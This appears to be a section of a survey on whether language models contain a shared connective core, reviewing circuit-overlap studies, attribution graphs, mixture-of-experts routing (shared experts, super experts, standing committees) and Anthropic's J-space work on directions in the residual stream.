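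### Shared blocks, separate neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. With heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56. Deleting another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as deleting its own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

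With individual neurons as nodes, that difference was 29.4 points, and the circuits hardly overlapped, except those for two closely related sets of science questions. But the neurons also varied a lot between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9% of an example's circuit.

Some of the overlap in components may come from the method. Li and Subramani also used a second attribution method, and its circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task. Circuits for two different tasks therefore overlapped more when found with one method than circuits for the same task did when found with two methods.

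In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The MLP blocks are weak evidence of a core. They are 4% of this model's components but up to 41% of a circuit, so each circuit may contain most of them. If each circuit had 25 of the 28 blocks, chosen at random, about 14 would be in all six.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the three heads, since the model has 672 heads in total. One is an attention sink, and the other two attend to relevant tokens whatever the task. Those two are better candidates for a core, but they could also do the same local job in each task without connecting anything.

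*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found "universal heads" that recur across tasks, typically in the first two layers. One in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the first token. Deleting another made the model give every answer option an extremely low probability. As with massive activations, a general breakdown after deleting a head doesn't show that the head carries information between processes.

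Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared far more tasks. They used 46, covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects. The table compares their results with the other studies, using the Jaccard index as a percentage. The chance values assume that components are equally likely to be chosen:

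| Circuits compared | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Names and colours, heads (Merullo and colleagues) | 78% | 4% |
| Versions of one task, edges (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) | 30–66% | 3% |
| Six tasks, heads and MLP blocks (Li and Subramani) | 56% | About 5% |
| Tasks in the same domain, neurons (Han and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.05% |
| Tasks in different domains, neurons (Han and colleagues) | 3.0% | 0.05% |

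Han and colleagues emphasise the fourfold difference between the last two rows, which is good evidence for specialised modules. But the overlap between domains is still about 60 times what chance would give. This is partly because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. However, even if they all came from the same tenth of the model, chance would give an overlap of only 0.5%. Some neurons therefore probably serve several domains.

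Those neurons don't seem to be critical. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. However, the researchers designed each task to represent a single domain, and a core that combines the work of different modules might contribute little to such tasks. A better test would use questions that require two kinds of reasoning, such as physical and social, and remove only the neurons that both domains share.

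### Cutoffs, ties and backup components

Measured overlap can change a lot with the cutoff for including components in a circuit. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found an overlap of about 20% between the heads used for grammar and arithmetic when it included weaker heads, but very little among the strongest ones. We would expect the opposite if the most important heads formed a shared core.

A fixed circuit size can also make two tasks look more alike than they are. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports that circuits for arithmetic and for grammar mostly couldn't do each other's tasks. But a circuit for writing sums out in words could also do calculations reasonably well when it contained the top 2.5% of edges. It transferred less well when the researchers kept only enough edges for 85% faithfulness on its own task, so the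 larger circuit probably included edges that its own task didn't need.

They also caution that low overlap doesn't prove the circuits are independent, because a few shared edges might account for much of the circuits' effect. A small shared core would produce this pattern. Weighting each edge by its effect, instead of counting all edges equally, would help to detect such a core.

Measured overlap can also depend on how ties between equally scored components are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose the next step in short logic proofs. Some were weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI researchers described in 2025. These keep most of their weights at zero, so their circuits are smaller and easier to inspect. The top ten heads in a dense model and a sparse one had a Jaccard index of 0.67, but many heads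 had equal scores, and the program had picked among them in numerical order. When ties were broken at random instead, the index fell to 0.03.

Backup components can hide overlap between circuits. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the model's preference for the right answer in two tasks. In the first task, when the head is patched, a second head adds 2.5 points, so the measured effect is only 0.5. In the second task, no other head compensates, and the measured effect is 3. With a cutoff of 1, the head is counted in only the second task's circuit, although both tasks use it. Patching heads in pairs would reveal the backup, but there are far more pairs to test than single heads.

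If a core has several parallel routes, as Shanahan expects, removing one component at a time will tend to underestimate how important each one is. Redundancy can also lead searches to pick different heads for similar tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different tasks about relations between words returned different sets of heads. The effects of intervening on those heads still transferred between the tasks, so the sets were not functionally separate.

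Overlap can also overstate how much two circuits have in common, because one head can do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of a particular kind of head, and that these heads produced the same outputs for both. It notes that a head reused by different tasks often produces different outputs in each. Such a head can still belong to a core, whose members should carry varied content, but sharing it isn't evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

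### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use features instead. These features are the units of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents a recognisable concept.

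An attribution graph describes one prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. The program freezes the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their values for that prompt, so that effects simply add up. The direct effect of node $s$ on node $t$ is then

$$a_{s\to t}=f_s^{\top}J\,g_t,$$

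where $f_s$ is what $s$ writes, $J$ carries it through the frozen model, and $g_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The full graph is too large to interpret, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%.

The graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for the part of a block's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and it can look like a powerful hub even though the graph doesn't explain how its output was computed.

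Frozen attention is a more serious problem when looking for a core, because an attribution graph shows what heads copied but not why they attended where they did. The inhibition heads in GPT2-Medium, for example, work by changing where other heads attend. If a core also worked by directing attention, the graph would leave out most of its influence.

Finding hubs that serve many prompts requires comparing graphs across prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the term "scaffold" for features that appear with the same role in the graphs of two different entities, and measures their share of the total influence. Some features will recur simply because they are often active. A feature that is active on 90% of prompts will be active on both of two random prompts 81% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a feature active on 1% of prompts. The null model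 should therefore preserve how often each feature is active. A feature that is active on most inputs may also be supplying a constant. One could check this by replacing its activation with its average, as researchers did with massive activations.

The transcoder's design can also create hubs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that transcoders trained separately for each layer tend to learn the same feature in successive layers. A signal that persists through ten layers could therefore become ten nodes, and if each node affects all the later ones, the ten nodes have 45 edges among them and look like a rich club. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, can represent the signal as a single node.

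Some evidence suggests that features don't recur much. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reconstructs a model's activations. The feature circuits were about as task-specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between examples.

### Removing what combines two skills

Sheng and Fu's sparse models allow a more direct test of whether some components combine the work of others. Some proofs in their experiments need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they removed the components that were in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule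 tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

This is the pattern test 4 is designed to detect, in which the parts still work but the model can no longer combine them. However, the result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers removed only components outside the single-rule circuits. When they compared removing smaller sets with removing matched components from the rest of the circuit, the results depended on the task.

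Each combined task also had its own set of these components. A core would have to help with many different combinations, so the next step would be to measure how much the five sets overlap, then remove only the components they share.

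## Do mixture-of-experts models have a core and a periphery?

Some mixture-of-experts models use a few of their experts far more than the rest, and some have experts that process every token by design. But none of the studies below shows that these experts carry information between the others, as a connective core would.

### How a router chooses experts

The router in each layer has one vector per expert, which it compares with the token's vector. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the calculation as

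$$s_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i(u\cdot e_i),\qquad h=u+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}s_i\,E_i(u),$$

where $u$ is the token's vector, $e_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$, and $E_i(u)$ is that expert's output. Suppose four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. The layer adds 0.5 times the first expert's output and 0.3 times the second's to the residual stream, and doesn't run the other two.

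Without correction, a router may send nearly every token to the same few experts, leaving the others with too little training. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty, $\alpha\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $f_i$ is the number of tokens that use expert $i$ divided by its fair share, and $P_i$ is its average score. With 63 experts and seven chosen per token, the sum is 1 if the load is even and 9 if every token uses the same seven experts. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to only 0.001 in their 16-billion-parameter model because stronger balancing would have harmed performance. *DeepSeek* (2025) describes another method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score when the router picks the top $k$.

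### The graph of experts used together

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, build one graph per layer. The nodes are experts, and the weight of an edge is the share of tokens for which the router picks both of the experts it connects. These edges don't represent communication. Experts in the same layer receive the same vector and work in parallel, so no expert's output reaches another until the next layer.

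In this graph, an expert's strength is $k-1$ times the share of tokens that use it. Perfect load balancing therefore gives every routed expert the same strength, which rules out hubs. Modules are still possible, because a router could always pick experts in fixed groups of eight and use each group equally often.

Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight per token. An average routed expert therefore processes about 3% of tokens. If we include the shared expert in the graph, its strength is 8, compared with an average of 0.25 for the routed experts. The shared expert is a hub by design, and load balancing makes hubs less likely among the routed experts.

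Unequal use can also create a false rich club. If the router chose experts independently, two experts that each served 30% of tokens would share 9% of them, while two that each served 5% would share 0.25%. Keeping only the heaviest 10% of edges, as Lee and colleagues do by default, would then mostly connect busy experts to each other. Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, avoid this by dividing joint use by what independent choices would give:

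$$\mathrm{NPMI}_{ij}=\frac{\log\big(p_{ij}/(p_ip_j)\big)}{-\log p_{ij}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens that use expert $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that use both $i$ and $j$. The score is 0 for independent experts and 1 for experts that the router always picks together.

### Shared experts

Dai and colleagues introduced shared experts to reduce duplication. Processing tokens on different subjects requires some of the same knowledge, so several routed experts might each learn it. A shared expert processes every token, so it can store this knowledge once and let the routed experts specialise.

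The main test in DeepSeekMoE used a model with two billion parameters, one shared expert and 63 routed experts. Disabling the shared expert and using one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83% rise in perplexity. DeepSeekMoE concludes that routed experts can't replace the shared one. That is true of the finished model, but a model trained without a shared expert might do nearly as well. GShard, an older design with 16 larger experts and no shared one, had a loss of 1.867 with the same amount of training and computation. That is only 0.059 higher, about a tenth of the increase from disabling the shared expert, and the difference in expert size accounts for part of it. Using one, two or four shared experts also made hardly any difference to the loss (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811).

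Developers still disagree about whether to include them:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Average use of a routed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| OLMoE (2024) | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (2024) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and R1 (2025) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B (2025) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
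| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% |

A shared expert is essentially a small version of the MLP block in an ordinary transformer, which also processes every token. It looks like a hub only because the other experts each process just some of the tokens. If processing every token were enough to make a component part of a core, every MLP block in an ordinary transformer would be part of one.

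### Super experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a few routed experts that models can't do without, although nobody designed them for that role. It identifies them by their unusually large outputs in the early layers that create massive activations. The table shows average accuracy before and after removing them. DeepSeek-R1 took harder tests than the others:

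| Model | Super experts | Accuracy, unchanged | Without super experts | Without random experts | Perplexity without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

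DeepSeek-R1's result looks a little like the pattern in test 4, because the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well but could no longer reason. However, it scored 5% on a four-option science test where guessing would get 25%, so it had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Small errors also accumulate in long answers. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 5,000-token solution would avoid one less than 1% of the time.

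Super experts probably supply a constant value. Removing all three from Qwen3 eliminated its massive activations, and researchers found in two LLaMA2 models that the values of massive activations hardly need to vary with the text. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the routers give super experts particularly high scores on attention-sink tokens. Removing a random expert is a weak control because its outputs are seldom as large. A better test would be to replace each super expert's output at the sink token with its average, as researchers did with massive activations.

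### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim that a small "standing committee" of routed experts dominates whatever the subject. They sorted MMLU questions into nine domains and recorded the router's weights at the last token of each prompt. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank.

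They found committees of one to five experts in every layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They say the committees consistently receive most of the routing weight, but their full results show this in only 15 of 90 layers. Ten of those are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five in Qwen3 and none in OLMoE.

A committee's share also depends mostly on its size. If the router always picks four particular experts out of six and weights all six equally, those four get 66.7% of the weight:

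| Model and layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share if always picked, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |

Committee members therefore don't get much more weight than the average chosen expert, but the router picks them for nearly every prompt. Wang and colleagues looked only at the last token, however, and multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", so this result may reflect which experts handle that ending.

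Such a committee could exist in a model that spreads tokens almost evenly across its experts. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite always routed the last token of a 500-token prompt to one particular expert, and routed the other tokens there at the average rate of 9.4%, that expert would still handle only 9.6% of all tokens. This might explain why Lee and colleagues, who averaged over whole questions and answers, found close to uniform routing in the same model.

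Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees. But in the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 committee members were also in the MMLU committee for the same layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but most of the membership changed with the text. Membership also changed with $k$, the number of experts the model picks. When they reduced it from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members were still on the committees.

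Wang and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when the committee was suppressed in layer 2, 9% in layer 10 and 3% in layer 26, while the share of prompts with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Even on the questions it answered, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests a general breakdown, or trouble producing an answer in the right format. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing equally busy experts outside the committee.

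Expert use in Qwen3-30B-A3B appears concentrated even when measurements aren't limited to the last token. Chakrabarti and colleagues measured five layers on Wikipedia text and found that the busier half of the experts received 94.5% of the traffic. In each layer, 18 to 30 of the 128 experts were almost unused. But the busier half is 64 experts, which is too many for a small core, and those that look idle on Wikipedia may handle code or mathematics.

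### Common words

Wang and colleagues suggest that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, because tokens such as "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose" are repeatedly routed to its experts. A simpler explanation is that these words occur in every subject, so any expert that specialises in them will look independent of subject.

Several other studies fit this explanation. *EMO* (2026) found that tokens with similar routing in a standard model form groups such as prepositions and definite articles. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the experts that process "bank" in a phrase about a river and one about finance. Few experts processed both, and those mostly handled determiners and other function words. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), the experts with the strongest causal effects tended to respond more to function words than domain-specific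 experts did.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the most important neurons inside the experts across domains. In OLMoE, the overlap was 24% for all tokens and 48% for only the words that appear in every domain. Vocabulary therefore accounts for part of the overlap between domains and part of the difference, but many of the important neurons for the same word still differ between contexts.

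*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a different pattern in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model spread function words over many experts, while one expert handled 78% of code tokens. Its router is unusual, so the result may not apply to standard designs.

Routers may also favour the same experts because their input vectors are similar. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, report that structure common to all tokens dominates these vectors. If each token's vector is a large common part $m$ plus a small individual part $\delta$, expert $i$ scores $e_i\cdot m+e_i\cdot\delta$, and the first term favours the same experts for every token. When Xiros and colleagues had the router compare each token with a running average instead, accuracy rose by 0.67 to 1.77 points and the experts matched linguistic categories better, so a model doesn't seem to need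 this bias.

### Specialised experts

There is also good evidence that some experts specialise. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found narrower specialists, including one expert for Java and another for web pages. A language model classified 86.7% of the sampled descriptions of the Java expert's features as about Java.

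Broad subject labels can hide this kind of specialisation. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that most experts received tokens from sources such as scientific papers and computer code at or below the rate expected from the whole collection. It suggests that an expert may cover several small, unrelated topics. Specialists can also coexist with a committee, since a router that selects eight experts could pick three generalists and five specialists.

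Across 13 datasets, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that some communities of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were active on most kinds of text, while others were active mainly on code or mathematics. Experts that the router picks together have gate weights, which affect when their neurons are active, that are only slightly similar (correlations of 0.08 to 0.21). The similarity of their other weights is almost unrelated to how often they are used together. These experts therefore probably do different work on similar inputs. *BuddyMoE* (2025) instead treats experts that are often used together as possible substitutes for each other.

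An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that community measures can be misleading. They trained Moonlight on maths problems while forcing tokens through experts shuffled across communities. The model's average test score was 3.6, compared with 28.3 when training only nudged the router towards its original choices. Yet the shuffled model's communities matched the original ones slightly better (0.642 against 0.631, where 1 is a perfect match).

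### From single layers to a core across layers

Most of these results concern one layer at a time. The committees in layers 8 and 9 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite each include an expert numbered 46, but the match is a coincidence because each layer has its own experts. For the committees to form a core, members in later layers would have to use what members in earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

Qwen3's super experts work in sequence, with one in each of three successive early layers adding to the same massive activations. They would look like a chain in a causal graph, but they seem to pass along little more than a growing constant. None of the three is on Wang and colleagues' committees for those layers, which is unsurprising if the super experts mainly process the first token.

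Tokens follow regular paths through the layers. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens use only a small fraction of the possible paths, but this is almost inevitable because there are far more possible paths than tokens anyone could test. Qwen3-30B-A3B has $128^{48}$, or about $10^{101}$, even if we count only the top expert in each layer. The share of tokens on the most common paths is more informative. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) traced 500 colons through Qwen3's 48 layers and found that colons in Python code, in clock times and before lists or explanations took visibly different paths. This looks more like several separate pathways than one core that all tokens pass through, although a token's vector changes only gradually between layers, which would make paths somewhat regular anyway.

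Shared experts are better candidates for a core across layers. Each can use the output of specialised experts in earlier layers, and specialised experts in later layers can use its output. But a graph of joint use can't show whether shared experts form a rich club. Two experts that process every token are always used together, so any random graph that preserves how often they are used will link them just as strongly.

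A direct test of whether the shared experts connect the specialists would need tasks that combine two specialities, such as writing a Java program to solve a geometry problem. Researchers could replace each shared expert's output with its average for the current word, which would keep the constant part of the output and any response to the word itself. If the shared experts do connect the specialists, the altered model should still write simple Java and solve simple geometry problems, but fail at tasks that require both.

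## Could the core be a shared subspace instead of a set of units?

It could. The best evidence so far for a connective core in a language model concerns directions in the residual stream, not heads, neurons or experts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026) found a set of directions in Anthropic's Claude models that hold intermediate results and make them available to many later computations. But they haven't shown that these directions connect separate modules, and nearly all the measurements come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

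### How a graph of units can hide a hub

Suppose ten early heads write along one direction in the residual stream, and ten later heads read along it. If the graph's nodes are heads, it has an edge from each writer to each reader, or 100 edges. Every head has ten edges, so none is a hub, and the graph has no triangles. If we add the direction as a node, 20 edges are enough. Each head then has one edge, and the direction is a hub with 20. Shanahan expects a core to reduce the number of connections in the same way.

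A graph of single coordinates can miss the hub too. If the direction spreads evenly over the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each coordinate carries only 0.13% of the signal's squared length. No coordinate stands out, and deleting any one of them hardly matters. (Outlier dimensions are unusual because they line up with single coordinates.)

### Reading and writing subspaces

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can make by mixing a few chosen directions. An attention head in GPT-2 small can write to a subspace of only 64 dimensions, and an MLP neuron reads one direction and writes one. Wang shows that the squared composition score measures how much the writer's directions overlap with the reader's:

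$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its direction $\ell$, $p_k$ is the reader's share in its direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two.

A score for two whole heads can miss a narrow channel between them. Suppose each head uses 64 directions equally, and the heads share exactly one direction, with all the others at right angles. Then $C=1/64=0.016$, less than half the chance level of 0.036, even though the shared direction carries a signal perfectly.

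*Talking Heads* describes low-dimensional channels of this kind between heads in different layers. It also reports that a model has trouble copying the right item from a text when a channel carries many items. Shanahan's core has limited capacity too, but a channel between a few particular heads is less widely shared than the core.

To find directions that matter to a whole model, Wang pooled the scores of all its heads and identified a two-dimensional subspace. Deleting this subspace removed 82–96% of the ability to copy from context in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Many heads in a model may therefore depend on the same two directions, but copying is only one ability, and deletion can't show whether the directions carry varied content or a constant.

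### Finding the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues started from the words a model might say. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The model's output matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is therefore a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector (J stands for Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives). Pushing the residual stream along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or a later one. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context.

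The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, so it isn't strictly a subspace. Without these limits, mixtures of J-lens vectors could typically reach any point in the stream, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The J-space covers very little of that full space.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a typical position in its middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were active, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions would. Coherent content appeared about 38% of the way through the layers. From about 92% onwards, the J-space mostly reflected the word the model was about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may only look empty because the method can't read them.

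Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including those it hadn't read yet. The vectors evidently represented the category together.

### Swapping and deleting its contents

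To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent the concept of a spider without writing the word. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the residual stream, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

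To test whether a direction outside the J-space would have worked just as well, the researchers measured the model's full representation of each hidden concept by a separate method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part worked in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the effect therefore passed through the J-space.

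They also tested whether different operations can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such operations, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries but none of 48 for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in J-space directions that the method misses.

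Some tasks don't use the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The broadest test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. Accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero in the most severe version, while accuracy on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely fell. Performance on translation, summarisation and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, as one would expect if the J-space normally holds the intermediate steps.

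This is close to the pattern that test 4 looks for. However, the tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while those it failed mostly involve producing new words. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that promote words, so the model could have lost words it needed later, even though the researchers left the ten most likely next tokens alone. Multiple-choice versions of the questions with hidden steps would help separate the two explanations.

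The swaps are better evidence, because a model that answers 6 after the swap can still reason and has combined the new animal with what it knows about legs.

### Components that read and write it

In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they amplified the output directions of the previous layer's neurons only about as strongly as random ones. How the researchers chose the J-lens vectors probably explains some of this difference, since a direction with a large average effect on the output has to affect later layers somehow. It can't explain all of it, because J-lens vectors in early layers had no such advantage. A fairer control would apply the same averaged matrix to random output directions instead of those for words.

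Gurnee and colleagues also matched each MLP neuron's weights against a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half directions from neurons in adjacent layers. In the middle layers, 60–65% of neurons best matched a J-lens vector, compared with 50% expected by chance and about 15% in earlier layers. In a related analysis, neurons mostly read from J-space-like directions at the start of the middle layers and wrote to them toward the end.

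Attention heads carry the J-space's content from one token to another. The researchers looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly while keeping them distinct, and called the top 1% in the middle layers "broadcast heads". When the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Deleting the broadcast heads reduced this to 9%, while deleting random heads from the same layers had no such effect. Deleting the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

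These heads could form a core of units that works alongside the core of directions. Researchers could test whether the heads pass information to each other and whether they are synergistic, like the heads Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in the middle layers of other models.

### Replies and replications

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The two neuroscientists helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, which predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections. The J-space instead uses the same units as everything else in the model. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but it matters here because a search for hub units would miss such a workspace.

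They also objected that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into a workspace. In response, the Anthropic researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. In early layers, the J-space activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other. This shows a threshold, but it isn't specific to the J-space, because the rest of the residual stream also developed one, somewhat later and less sharply.

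Dehaene and Naccache also thought twenty-five active concepts seemed too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. The list experiments partly address this objection. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while silently doing a sum and thinking about an unrelated concept. The answer to the sum became prominent in the J-space in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model did only the sum. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity, though perhaps not one like that of humans.

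They also object that a transformer has no recurrent activity to sustain a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can serve as a limited number of recurrent steps. This makes the difference smaller, but late layers still can't broadcast to earlier ones.

A harsher reply, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. It also says that experiments on language models are hard to control and that this work is unlikely ever to be peer-reviewed. Whatever the J-space implies about consciousness, its role in exchanging information is falsifiable, because although the method guarantees some link between J-lens vectors and speech, swapping the spider vector for the ant vector could still fail to change the model's answer when it adds up legs.

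Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of replies that the Anthropic researchers invited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code so others can check the main results. They don't know whether small models have a J-space as rich as Claude's.

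### The four tests for directions

| Test | Version for directions | Evidence on the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concentrated connections | More components read or write the direction than a random one | Good, though the method may exaggerate it |
| 2. Links within the core | Components read one core direction and write another | A few examples, no overall measure |
| 3. Reach across modules | The readers and writers belong to different modules | Not tested |
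| 4. Exchange of varied content | Swapping the content changes later results appropriately | Good for some kinds of content |

Test 1 carries over fairly easily, but a stream has infinitely many directions, so a search will always find one that is read more heavily than average. Even if the 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks read in random directions, the most heavily read direction would still be read about 2.25 times as heavily as the average. Researchers should either choose the directions in advance or compare the result with the same search on randomly rotated weights.

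Test 2 needs a new measure, because directions don't send anything to each other by themselves. If a component multiplies what it reads by a matrix $M$ to get what it writes, it links direction $u$ to direction $v$ with strength $|v^{\top}Mu|$. One could sum this strength over all components and compare the total with that for randomly rotated directions. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49, which suggests that components create such links by using one result to produce the next. The test may matter less for directions, since two processes that share a direction can communicate without any link inside the core.

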